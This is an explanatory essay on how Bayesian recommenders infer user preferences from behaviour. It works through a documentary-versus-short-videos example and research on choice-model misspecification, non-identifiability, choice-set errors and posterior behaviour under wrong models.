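# Acting on inferred user preferences: how a personal recommender fails when its model of the user is wrong

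## How a recommender turns evidence about a user into an action

A personal recommender is a program that picks things for one person, such as the next post in a social feed, a product on a shopping site, a flight or a film. A language-model assistant that keeps notes from earlier conversations does the same job whenever it fills in a detail the user left out. Nobody can directly observe what a person wants, so the program must choose based on the person's clicks, purchases, settings and remarks.

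*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), written partly by people who work on large recommenders, reports that most commercial systems optimise some form of engagement at their core and mix in many other signals. Engagement means observable use, such as clicks and time spent. Optimising it is harmless as long as people engage most with what is best for them. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (2020) instead treats engagement purely as evidence. It models the value of a recommendation as a hidden variable and estimates the probability that an item had value, given that the user clicked on it or shared it. This approach is based on Bayesian decision theory, and an example with two kinds of user and two options can show all the parts of that theory.

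### From evidence to belief to action

Suppose an agent recommends either a documentary or a run of short videos each evening. Some users want to learn something and others want to relax. The utilities below measure how good each outcome is for each kind of user.

| | Documentary | Short videos |
|---|---|---|
| User who wants to learn | 10 | 0 |
| User who wants to relax | 4 | 8 |

The preference parameter, θ, determines how much the user values each outcome, and its value is unknown to the agent. In this example θ is either "learner" or "relaxer", but in a real system it might be a long list of weights, one for each feature of a film or a flight. The agent starts with a prior, which is the probability it gives each value of θ before observing any behaviour. Here the prior is 50:50.

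Write p for the probability that the user is a learner. The expected utility of an action is its utility for each kind of user, weighted by how probable that kind is:

EU(documentary) = 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p

EU(short videos) = 0·p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 8p

The documentary is the better choice when 14p > 4, which means p is above 2/7, or about 0.286. At the prior, the comparison is 7 to 4 in its favor. The threshold is well below one half because a learner who gets short videos loses 10, while a relaxer who gets the documentary loses only 4. So the documentary is still the better choice at p = 0.4, even though the user is then more likely to be a relaxer.

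Now the agent watches the user for an evening. To learn anything from what it sees, it needs a choice model, P(evidence | θ), which gives the probability of each observed behaviour for each possible θ. The agent assumes that learners open short videos on 20% of evenings and relaxers on 80%. The prior and the choice model together make up the user model. Bayes' rule then turns the prior into a posterior, the agent's probabilities over θ once it has taken the evidence into account:

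P(θ | evidence) = P(evidence | θ) · P(θ) / P(evidence)

If the user opens short videos that evening, the posterior probability p that the user is a learner is (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2. This is below 2/7, so the recommender switches from the documentary to short videos, which now have an expected utility of 6.4 against 5.2 for the documentary. If the user had not opened them, p would have risen to 0.8 and the recommender would have kept the documentary. An agent's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes for each body of evidence.

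Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, treat preference inference as inverse planning. The modeller writes down how a person with given wants would plan and choose, then works backwards from the person's choices to infer their wants. Social networking sites, which use past behaviour to select stories and adverts, were one of their motivating cases. They credit Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) with the Bayesian version of inverse planning. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already combined a prior with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions (roughly, utility functions for tasks with many steps). Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, then restated that problem as one of finding out preferences.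 Evans and colleagues mainly added a richer choice model, in which the person may hold false beliefs or give in to temptation.

### Regret, and how well a good recommender can do

Regret is the utility a user loses when the agent doesn't take the best action for that user. In the table above, regret is 10 for a learner who gets short videos and 4 for a relaxer who gets the documentary. The action with the highest expected utility is also the one with the lowest expected regret. The expected regrets, 10p for short videos and 4(1 − p) for the documentary, are equal at p = 2/7.

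An agent can reason correctly and still incur regret. Suppose it is exactly right that 20% of learners and 80% of relaxers open short videos on a given evening. An agent that ignores behaviour recommends the documentary to everybody, and its average regret is 2, because half its users are relaxers who lose 4 each. An agent that watches one evening and then applies Bayes' rule lowers the average to 1.4. It can't reach zero on that evidence, because one learner in five opens short videos and gets more of them, and one relaxer in five doesn't and gets the documentary.

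Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured something close to this on a larger problem. Each of their 624 possible simulated users chooses among three flights per round, according to preferences over departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Their "Bayesian Assistant" starts from a uniform prior and updates after seeing each choice. Its choice model correctly assumes that users always take the flight with the highest utility. Even so, when tested on fresh sets of flights, it picked the user's favourite only 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, where guessing would give 33%.

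Language models without special training did much worse. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, scored 37% after the first round and still 37% after the fifth. In *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) write that such models often rely on simple heuristics, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option. The models tested date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the gap is probably out of date. Gemma reached 76% in the final round after training on the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, including the wrong ones, but only 61% after training on the correct answers.

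A good recommendation is also weak evidence that the belief behind it is good. In the documentary example, the recommender takes the same action for every value of p from 0.29 to 1. This is why Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs*, used the internal activations of the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained to estimate what each one represented about the user. They found that the model trained on correct answers held more information about the user's preferences than it used in its recommendations. Belief and action can therefore go wrong separately, and a count of bad recommendations doesn't show which one did.

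### The Boltzmann choice model

The 20% and 80% in the example are numbers that a designer might simply write down. A system with thousands of items needs a formula, and the usual one is the Boltzmann choice model:

P(a | θ) ∝ exp(β·U(a, θ))

Here U(a, θ) is the utility of option a for a user with preferences θ. Dividing by the sum of the same expression over all the options the user could have chosen gives the probabilities. The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the user picks the better option. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the user always picks the best option. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) attributes the model to Luce's 1959 work. Evans and colleagues also use it, but write α instead of β.

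The value of β matters a good deal to what the agent does. Put the utilities from the documentary example into the formula, treat an opening as a choice between the same two options, and start again from the 50:50 prior:

| β | Learner opens short videos | Relaxer opens short videos | P(learner) after one opening | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | documentary |
| 0.1 | 27% | 60% | 0.31 | documentary |
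| 0.35 | 3% | 80% | 0.04 | short videos |
| very large | 0% | 100% | 0 | short videos |

When β is 0.1, a single opening is not enough to change the recommendation, but when β is 0.35, it makes the agent nearly certain that the user is a relaxer. (No single β gives the original pair of 20% and 80%, which amounts to assuming that learners choose less reliably than relaxers.) *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that setting β too high is particularly harmful to the inference.

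The model assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and make mistakes only by chance. The odds between two options depend only on the gap between their utilities, so mistakes are common when the utilities are close and rare when they are far apart. The formula leaves out habit, prominent placement on the screen and cravings the user will regret, unless the designer counts them as part of utility. It also assumes that the user considered exactly the options in the sum. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that this set is often implicit. For example, switching a robot off is informative because the person could have left it running. An agent that gets the set of alternatives wrong may draw worse conclusions.

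Another built-in assumption is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that a new option doesn't change the odds between the old ones. Suppose a relaxer with β = 0.35 picks the documentary 20% of the time. If we add a second feed of short videos, just as good as the existing one, the formula's probability for the documentary falls to 11%. A real person might well treat the two feeds as one option and choose the documentary as often as before.

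Designers use the Boltzmann model partly because it is convenient, but there is also an argument for it. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula for a person who settles for "good enough", meaning someone whose choices fall short of the best available by a fixed amount on average. Among all the choice patterns that fit this description, the Boltzmann distribution has the maximum entropy, so it adds the fewest assumptions. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that the model is useful but still want alternatives, because people depart from their best option in systematic ways that random noise doesn't describe. Both points seem right. The model is a reasonable starting point for a designer who knows nothing about a user's errors, but psychologists know quite a lot about people's errors, which is a reason to look for alternatives.

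### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists call a preference inferred from a person's choices a revealed preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the idea is attractive because, if people choose what they judge best, an observer can infer from their behaviour what they prefer and even how strongly. A stated preference is what the user says they want, in an instruction, a setting or a survey. Someone who opens short videos most evenings and has ticked "more documentaries" in the settings has a revealed preference for short videos and a stated preference for documentaries.

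A Bayesian agent treats a ticked box and a click as evidence about θ, not as θ itself. It needs a choice model for each. For the box, the model estimates how likely a learner is to tick it, and how likely a relaxer is to tick it if they think they ought to watch more documentaries. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) applies this approach to language. A simulated agent books flights at a user's request and uses each request to update its posterior over the user's general preferences, so that it can later choose among flights the user has never mentioned. Deciding what to do when an instruction contradicts the agent's inference is harder, and Bayes' rule resolves the conflict only if the choice models are right for both the instruction and the evidence behind the inference.

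### Uncertainty, non-identifiability and misspecification

An agent can fail to know what its user wants in different ways, and the remedies differ too.

The recommender is usually uncertain about θ because it has little evidence so far, so its posterior is spread over more than one value. More evenings of evidence will resolve this uncertainty if the choice model is right and the two kinds of user behave differently. For example, five openings in a row lower the probability that the user is a learner from 0.5 to below 0.001.

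Non-identifiability means that different preferences predict the same behaviour. Suppose the app starts playing short videos as soon as anyone launches it, so learners and relaxers "open" them equally often. The two likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, and p is still 0.5 after a thousand evenings. The agent keeps recommending the documentary, so every relaxer still loses 4 a night. The agent needs a different kind of evidence, such as whether the user watches to the end.

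Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, note that this sort of ambiguity is harmless when all the preferences that fit the data lead to the same action. For instance, adding 100 to both of a relaxer's utilities changes neither the choices that the Boltzmann formula predicts nor the recommendation. Rescaling the utilities, however, can change the recommendation. The formula contains β and U only as a product, so it predicts the same choices for an unreliable chooser who cares a lot and a reliable one who cares less. If learners value the documentary at 5 instead of 10 but choose twice as reliably, they behave just as before, yet the threshold for recommending it moves from 2/7 to 4/9. At p = 0.4 the right recommendation depends on which of these is true, and this can't be determined from those choices.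 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite an extreme case from Armstrong and Mindermann, who showed that when an agent learns a person's preferences and errors together, even a bias towards simpler explanations does not rule out that the person is acting to frustrate their own preferences.

A user model is misspecified when it does not allow for the true relation between the user's wants and behaviour. Suppose learners in fact open short videos on 60% of evenings. One opening should then leave p at about 0.43, and the documentary is still the better choice. The agent assumes a rate of 20%, so it computes 0.2 and switches. If it had allowed for both rates, it would have been uncertain which was right, and evidence could have helped to settle the question. Because it allowed only 20%, no posterior it can compute will include the true rate. Even a posterior of 0.99 is unreliable, because it depends on the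 same faulty choice model.

Skalse and Abate (*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2024) think that some misspecification of the choice model is unavoidable in practice, because a full account of how human wants produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Most models in use assume some form of noisy optimality. The mathematical analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) suggests that even very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the preferences that the agent infers.

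## Where the model of the user goes wrong

A user model can be wrong about how a person chooses, what options they had, what they knew and were planning, or which qualities of an outcome they care about. Any of these errors can cause the recommender to infer the wrong preferences, θ. The inferred preferences may still predict the person's clicks well, so the error is easy to miss.

### How the user chooses

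Suppose a student on a course website has nine days to finish a tedious assignment, cares about it a lot, and does it on the last day. Steinhardt and Evans simulate a case like this in their 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with a character called Alice. Finishing later earns Alice slightly less, so a perfect planner would do the task on the first day or never. After Alice has waited six days, a model that assumes perfect planning plus random noise assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. A course recommender built on that model would stop reminding her when a reminder would help.

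A second model in the simulation allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward drops steeply over the first short delay and more gently after that. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. When the thirtieth day comes, the person switches and takes the $100. This model, which allows for such reversals, never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring.

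Allowing for temptation can reverse a conclusion about a person's tastes. Evans and colleagues gave their model data on a person who ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café, since someone who prefers it may still give in when donuts are close at hand. A model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise.

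Habits and false beliefs cause similar errors. Someone who opens a short-video app every time they unlock their phone is hardly choosing, but the Boltzmann model counts each opening as evidence that they value short videos. Someone who clicks on a video because its misleading thumbnail showed a recipe may want recipes but have no interest in that channel. Steinhardt and Evans describe a person who walks to a café without knowing it has closed. An agent that assumes the person knew would infer that they wanted a walk.

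Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, asked how much of the damage comes from people's biases and how much from modelling those biases wrongly. They used simulated people because a real person's true reward function is unknown, so inferences about it can't be checked. The simulations covered eight kinds of bias, including myopia, optimism and loss aversion. For seven of the eight, an agent that knew the bias could learn more about the person's rewards from biased behaviour than from perfectly rational behaviour, in at least one setting of the bias.

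Their driving simulation shows how this can happen. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four sets of preferences tested, so the agent did no better than guessing among the four. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if they cared enough about speed, so the agent could learn a good deal about their preferences from how they drove.

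Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice did far more harm than the biases themselves, and the agent could end up worse off than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one case, a person stands in a small grid with one reward near the bottom and another at the top. The person plans at most four steps ahead, which is too short to take in the top reward, and so walks to the bottom one. A Boltzmann chooser would take that path only if the bottom reward were not much smaller than the top one, so an agent using that model draws that conclusion, even though the walk carries no information about the top reward.

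Each reward in the grid has five possible values, which we can take to be 0 to 4, so there are 25 combinations. If all are equally likely, the true one starts with a probability of 4%. If the top reward is worth 4 and the bottom 1, and we ignore distances and obstacles, a Boltzmann model with β = 1 gives the person only a 5% chance of walking to the bottom. One such walk therefore lowers the probability of the true combination to about 0.4%. An agent that accounts for the person's short horizon learns only that the bottom reward is above 0, which raises that probability from 4% to 5%. A recommender makes the Boltzmann mistake when someone picks tonight's short videos over a language course whose benefits come in a year, and it infers that they don't value speaking the language.

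The agent doesn't need to model the bias perfectly. In many of Chan and colleagues' tests, an agent that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. Assuming the wrong form of myopia was also better than ignoring myopia. The tests used small simulated worlds, though, and real users have several biases at once.

Theorists disagree about how accurate the choice model has to be, partly because they consider different errors. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) work out exactly how far behaviour may depart from each standard model before the inference fails, and in 2024 they found very little tolerance for such departures. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also construct tiny departures that produce huge errors,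 but these have to fall exactly on the actions in the data. They prove that the expected error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the choice model, provided the true and assumed behaviour both meet a smoothness condition. This result is useful to designers improving an already decent model, but less so for a habitual or tempted user, for whom the Boltzmann model may be far off to begin with.

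*A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (Krause and Oosterhuis, 2025) reports a test closer to ordinary recommenders. It simulated 500 users who repeatedly chose from random sets of four items, then fitted choice models that assumed either the right or the wrong kind of random error. The wrong models ranked the items almost perfectly, but their probabilities for what users would choose from a large catalogue were badly off. So the wrong choice model may be good enough for a recommender that only needs to put items in order, but an agent that has to weigh a loss of 10 against a loss of 4 needs more than the order. Even the good rankings came from data in which every item had the same chance of appearing, which is rarely true of a real feed.

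### What the user could have chosen

The Boltzmann formula compares the chosen option with everything else the agent thinks the user could have picked. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. An agent that assumes the shopper considered both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

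On a streaming service, a user might not notice a documentary just below the edge of the screen. In the documentary example with β = 0.35, if the user opens short videos and the agent assumes that both options were in view, the probability that the user is a learner drops from 0.5 to 0.04. If only the short videos were in view, the probability should have stayed at 0.5, because learners and relaxers would have been equally likely to open them. Krause and Oosterhuis note that platforms may find it hard to track everything a user saw, and that users also find items elsewhere.

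Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across a grid containing lava, and gave the agent various incorrect sets of routes that those people could choose from. The table shows the agent's regret relative to an agent given the correct set, so a negative number means that the mistake happened to help.

| Was the best route open to the person? | The set the agent assumed | Mean regret |
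|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Some routes missing, some added | −0.001 |
| No, but the agent assumed it was | Too large | 0.23 |
| No, but the agent assumed it was | Some routes missing, some added | 2.06 |

Most mistakes changed nothing, since the median regret was zero in every row, but a few did great damage. In the worst cases, the person picked the less bad of two bad routes. The agent's list of the person's options left out the worse route and included better ones that the person could not have taken. The chosen route then looked like the worst available, so the agent inferred that the person liked long routes through lava. A film recommender could make the same mistake if someone picks the less bad of two films on a plane and it compares that choice with the good films in its own catalogue.

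Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because this makes the worst kind of mistake less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, argue for assuming too few. In their example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee and can't help spilling most of it. If the robot assumes that the person could have kept the cup upright, it infers that they wanted to spill the coffee.

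They prove that an agent that assumes people had more options than they did can, in the worst case, become certain of the wrong preferences. If it assumes they had fewer, it can at worst learn nothing. When its list of options contains only the one the person took, every θ makes that choice equally likely, so the posterior equals the prior. In the documentary example, an agent that learns nothing keeps recommending the documentary, which leaves a relaxer 4 worse off. An agent that wrongly counts an unseen documentary as a rejected option will switch to short videos, which leaves a learner 10 worse off. Learning nothing is the safer error here only because the action that looks best under the prior is tolerable.

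The proofs assume that the person always picks their best available option, that the agent's list includes the option they picked, and that no two options have exactly the same reward. The first assumption makes the probability of each choice either 0 or 1, so a longer list can only rule out more preferences. If the agent allows for noise in the person's choices, a longer list lowers the probability of the observed choice under every θ, which doesn't necessarily narrow the posterior. In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, where the agent allowed for noise, shorter lists tended to make it overconfident when the best route was available to the person.

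Jonnavittula and Losey dropped these assumptions in a study with ten students who steered a robot arm through three tasks. Their method compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, and it inferred what the students wanted more accurately than a method that assumed they could have demonstrated any movement. Such a small study of one robot arm is weak evidence about recommenders, but the two papers agree more than their advice suggests, because in both the serious damage comes from options the person never had. A recommender can avoid much of this damage by recording what was on the screen and not treating unseen items as rejected.

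### What the user knows and plans

A user often knows things that the agent doesn't. Someone may turn down the cheapest flight because it lands after the last train has left the airport, while the booking assistant infers that they don't mind paying more.

Plans are even harder to infer, because the data may not show their goal. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who reads course notes and Wikipedia online most days, then passes an exam and gets an internship. The logs probably include the reading but not the exam or the internship. A recommender with only the reading data may infer that the person loves organic chemistry and keep recommending it after the exam. Many services also have brief snapshots of many people instead of a long history of each one. Two users who behave differently today might have different goals or be at different stages of the same plan.

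A model can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about what the person wants. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which someone does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day, but small mistakes about how the tasks lead to it can push its accuracy below 99%. A designer who selects models by accuracy may then keep the wrong one. Its error shows up when a shortcut to the goal appears and the model predicts that the person will carry on with the boring task.

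They consider the objection that real behaviour has more detail than this, since people study for an exam differently from how they read for fun, and that a model that inferred their goal could use those details to predict better. They think this is reasonable but wouldn't count on it, because simple models have predicted better than more faithful ones before. In language modelling, systems that treated text as a plain sequence predicted the next word better than systems built on grammatical structure.

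### What the user cares about

Sometimes the model leaves out the thing a user cares about. Suppose a viewer is hard of hearing and picks films with subtitles, but the recommender describes films only by genre, length, cast and language. Most of the subtitled films in the catalogue are foreign, so the recommender infers that the viewer likes foreign films. It then suggests a French film dubbed into English without subtitles, and passes over the few subtitled films in the viewer's own language. No value of θ describes this viewer correctly, because θ doesn't include subtitles. This is also a reason to take a direct instruction seriously, since the user may be asking for something the model can't represent. Steinhardt and Evans point out that some preferences, such as those about physical activities, may hardly show up in what people do on a computer.

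Adding the missing feature would fix the subtitles, but some preferences are about things that are hard to turn into a feature. *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on how an AI could learn human values, argues that what people value depends mostly on latent variables in their picture of the world. A latent variable is something a person infers rather than observes directly, such as whether a friend is happy or a news story is true. People also want the thing itself and not just a belief in it, so someone who wants a friend to be happy would not be satisfied with photos of the friend smiling.

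An agent therefore has to get the weights right and also apply them to the right variables. The learner in the documentary example wants to understand something new, but the recommender tracks whether an item is labelled "documentary". It could correctly estimate that learning matters a lot to this user and still recommend slick, inaccurate films that carry the label. Asking the user to rate the films may not help, because a viewer persuaded by a false claim may sincerely report having learned something.

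The problem is worse when a person's concept doesn't match anything in the world, as in the essay's example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. A shop assistant program has a similar problem when a customer wants a crystal that will cleanse their aura. The program will predict poorly if it adopts the customer's picture of the world, but if it uses its own, it can't define what the customer wants. Ordinary concepts are easier to match. According to the essay, even an observer with a very different view of the world could recognise a tree as a pattern and use it for prediction. "Documentary" is probably easy enough to match in this way, but "learned something" is much harder.

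The essay also describes values that no choice can reveal, such as concern for people whom one's actions will never affect. For example, a shopper may care whether the workers who made a shirt earned a decent wage. If the shopper has no reason to think one shirt is better than another in this respect, they will buy the same shirts whether they care or not.

### Opposite preferences that fit the same behaviour

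Steinhardt and Evans imagine a long-term smoker, Bob, who would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts what he does in a wide range of situations, and so does the theory that he is addicted and doesn't value it. But the first theory suggests offering him cigarettes, and the second suggests not offering them.

The documentary example can reproduce this exactly if the utilities stay the same but some learners also feel a pull towards short videos when the app is in front of them. This pull affects what they choose but doesn't make their evening any better. Its strength is 14 on the same scale as the utilities.

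| | Relaxer, no bias | Learner who feels the pull |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the documentary | 4 | 10 |
| Utility of short videos | 8 | 0 |
| Extra pull of short videos | 0 | 14 |
| Advantage of short videos when choosing | 8 − 4 = 4 | 0 + 14 − 10 = 4 |
| Chance of opening short videos at β = 0.35 | 80% | 80% |
| Best recommendation | short videos | documentary |

The Boltzmann formula depends only on the advantage, which is 4 in both columns. At every value of β, the two users therefore make this choice with the same probabilities, and observing it on more evenings can't distinguish them.

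*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general version. It splits a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the rewards into behaviour, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner may ignore the rewards. An agent that assumes nothing about the planner can't avoid this problem by hedging, because whatever it does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible regret.

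The simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not be the right one. In the table, choosing by simplicity would favour the relaxer, who needs no extra pull, even if the user isn't one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this method fails more badly in general. If you flip the sign of every reward in an explanation, and flip the planner so that it pursues the worst outcome instead of the best, the behaviour is unchanged and the explanation is barely longer. They also argue, less formally, that the explanation most people would find reasonable is longer than some absurd ones, such as one in which the person has no preferences and just acts as they do.

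So the agent needs assumptions about people that observation alone can't supply, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. Steinhardt and Evans discuss one candidate, that people choose more in line with their values when they think more about a decision. Suppose the recommender asks in the morning what the user would like to watch that evening, and assumes that the pull is absent in the morning. The learner would then pick the documentary 97% of the time, and the relaxer would pick it 20% of the time. Starting from even odds between these two users, one morning choice of the documentary raises the probability that the user is the learner to 0.83.

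Attempts to avoid temptation are informative too. In one scenario from Evans and colleagues, a person takes a longer route to the café to avoid passing the donut shop. Similarly, a learner who knows that short videos tempt them might set a daily limit, while an unbiased relaxer has no reason to. The recommender could also ask the user the next day how good the evening was.

All of this evidence depends on an assumption about which choices reflect the user's preferences. A sceptic could say that the evening choice shows what the user really wants, and that the morning choice shows only what they would like to be seen watching. Earlier recommendations may also have created the pull towards the evening choice, which makes it less clear which choice should count. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people nonetheless judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, and they infer that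 people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. The designer of a recommender has to build those assumptions in for the system to have them.

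## What more data does when the model is wrong

More evidence eventually corrects a bad prior in the user model, as long as the prior gave the truth some probability. It doesn't correct a bad choice model, because the agent uses that same model to interpret each new piece of evidence.

### A tired learner

Suppose the user in the documentary example is a learner who comes home tired and opens short videos on 70% of evenings. The agent assumes that learners open them on 20% of evenings and relaxers on 80%, and it starts by treating the two types as equally likely. The table compares this agent with one that has the correct figure for this learner.

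| Evidence | P(learner) if the agent assumes 20% | P(learner) if the agent assumes 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 evenings, 3 openings | 1/65 | 0.40 |
| 10 evenings, 7 openings | 1/257 | 0.57 |
| 100 evenings, 70 openings | about 1 in 10²⁴ | 0.94 |

Under the wrong model, each opening multiplies the odds that the user is a learner by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and each evening without one multiplies them by 4. Three openings make the odds 1 to 64. Over ten evenings with seven openings, the three evenings without one cancel out three of the openings, and the other four make the odds 1 to 256. With the right figure, an opening multiplies the odds by only 0.875 and an evening without one by 1.5, so the same ten evenings slightly favour the learner.

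More evidence therefore makes the wrong model worse. After ten evenings, the agent is almost certain that it should recommend short videos, which leave this user worse off by 10 a night, and it expects to gain almost nothing by asking.

### The closest hypothesis wins

Statisticians measure how far a hypothesis is from the true behaviour with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a behaviour that either happens or doesn't, with true probability q and predicted probability p, it is

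D(q ‖ p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

With more than two possible behaviours, the sum has one such term for each. The divergence is zero when the prediction is right and positive otherwise. For the tired learner, D(0.7 ‖ 0.8) is 0.028 and D(0.7 ‖ 0.2) is 0.583. The relaxer hypothesis predicts this user's behaviour much better, although it is wrong about what the user wants.

The log odds move towards "relaxer" by an average of 0.555 each evening, which is the gap between the two divergences. Individual evenings vary, but over many evenings the drift outweighs the variation, so the posterior settles on "relaxer". With the right figure for tired learners, the log odds drift towards "learner" by 0.028 an evening, about a twentieth of the speed at which the wrong model approaches the wrong answer.

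Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a particular set of parameter values. This set contains only the true value if the model is correct, but may contain several values if it isn't. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) give a modern version of this result in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, where the posterior concentrates near whichever hypotheses allowed by the prior diverge least from the true distribution.

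For a short list of hypotheses, it is enough that each has some prior probability, that the evenings are independent and alike, and that no hypothesis treats something the user does as impossible. A continuous θ needs stronger conditions. For example, the theorem in *Posterior consistency in misspecified models for i.n.i.d response* (2014) requires a compact set of parameter values (roughly, bounded and including its edges) and some prior probability near the best value. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013) show by example in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* that prior probability near the best value isn't enough by itself.

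The two hypotheses can also be equally far from the truth, as they are if the learner opens short videos on exactly half of evenings. The log odds then wander up and down without settling, so the agent can be nearly certain of "learner" one month and of "relaxer" some months later, even though the user hasn't changed. Berk gave an example of this failure to converge and later, in *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), found conditions under which the posterior does settle on one point even though the model is wrong.

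What the recommender shows affects what the user opens, so evenings are not really independent of it. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study agents whose actions shape their evidence, and note that those actions sometimes do not converge.

### A good fit can hide the error

A designer who compared the agent's predictions with the tired learner's behaviour would see little wrong. The agent expects a relaxer to open short videos on 80% of evenings, and the learner opens them on 70%. Over ten evenings, a genuine relaxer would have about a 32% chance of opening them on seven or fewer.

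Over 100 evenings the mismatch would begin to show, since a genuine relaxer has only about a 1% chance of 70 or fewer openings. But Bayes' rule only compares the listed hypotheses with each other, so the designer would have to check separately whether any of them fits well.

Even then, the obvious repair, estimating the rationality parameter β from the data, could make things worse. Under the Boltzmann model, a relaxer with β = 0.21 opens short videos on 70% of evenings, so the model now fits the data perfectly. The agent still infers the wrong preferences, but there is no longer a mismatch to warn the designer.

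### Small errors in the choice model

The tired learner is very different from what the agent assumed. Theorists disagree about how accurate a choice model has to be, but mostly when the errors are smaller than this one.

Hong and colleagues consider an agent that chooses the single θ that makes the observed behaviour most probable. They measure the choice model's error by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's true behaviour. Their pessimistic theorem applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as pushing a joystick by any amount. For any dataset and any assumed choice model, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as you like, but for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible.

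To construct this person, we start with the assumed model and pick a θ far from the one the agent would infer. For that θ alone, we raise the probability density in a tiny window around each action in the dataset. The windows are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes, but the recorded actions are now most probable under the chosen θ. An agent whose model included the windows would infer that θ. The actual agent uses the original model, so it infers a different one.

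The construction is adversarial because Hong and colleagues place the windows after seeing the data. They require the recorded actions to be the person's most likely ones, but the windows hold so little total probability that the person would hardly ever produce a dataset that fell entirely inside them. The windows must also narrow as the dataset grows. They require a continuous range of actions, which a user picking from a list of films doesn't have, so this particular construction doesn't threaten an ordinary recommender.

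Their optimistic theorem limits the expected error:

E[‖θ̂ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[D(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)]

Here θ̂ is the inferred preference parameter and θ\* is the true one. The average on the right-hand side covers the situations the person encounters, with both behaviours calculated at θ\*. Errors about situations that never arise therefore do not affect it. The theorem also assumes that the correct model would recover θ\* from the data.

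The constant c comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which requires the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards in θ at a rate of at least c, under both the true and the assumed behaviour. Informally, once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it can't become more attractive again as θ rises further. This seems plausible for someone choosing between chocolate and vanilla, but it fails in a small navigation problem that Hong and colleagues describe, where going up is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6.

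The documentary example shows when the bound is useful. Let θ run from 0 for a learner to 1 for a relaxer, with the utilities changing evenly in between, and use the Boltzmann model with β = 0.35. The largest c this model permits is about 0.68.

| How often a learner opens short videos | Inferred θ (true value 0) | Squared error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, as the model assumes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
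| 4% | 0.07 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| 70% | 0.89 | 0.79 | 5.5 or more |

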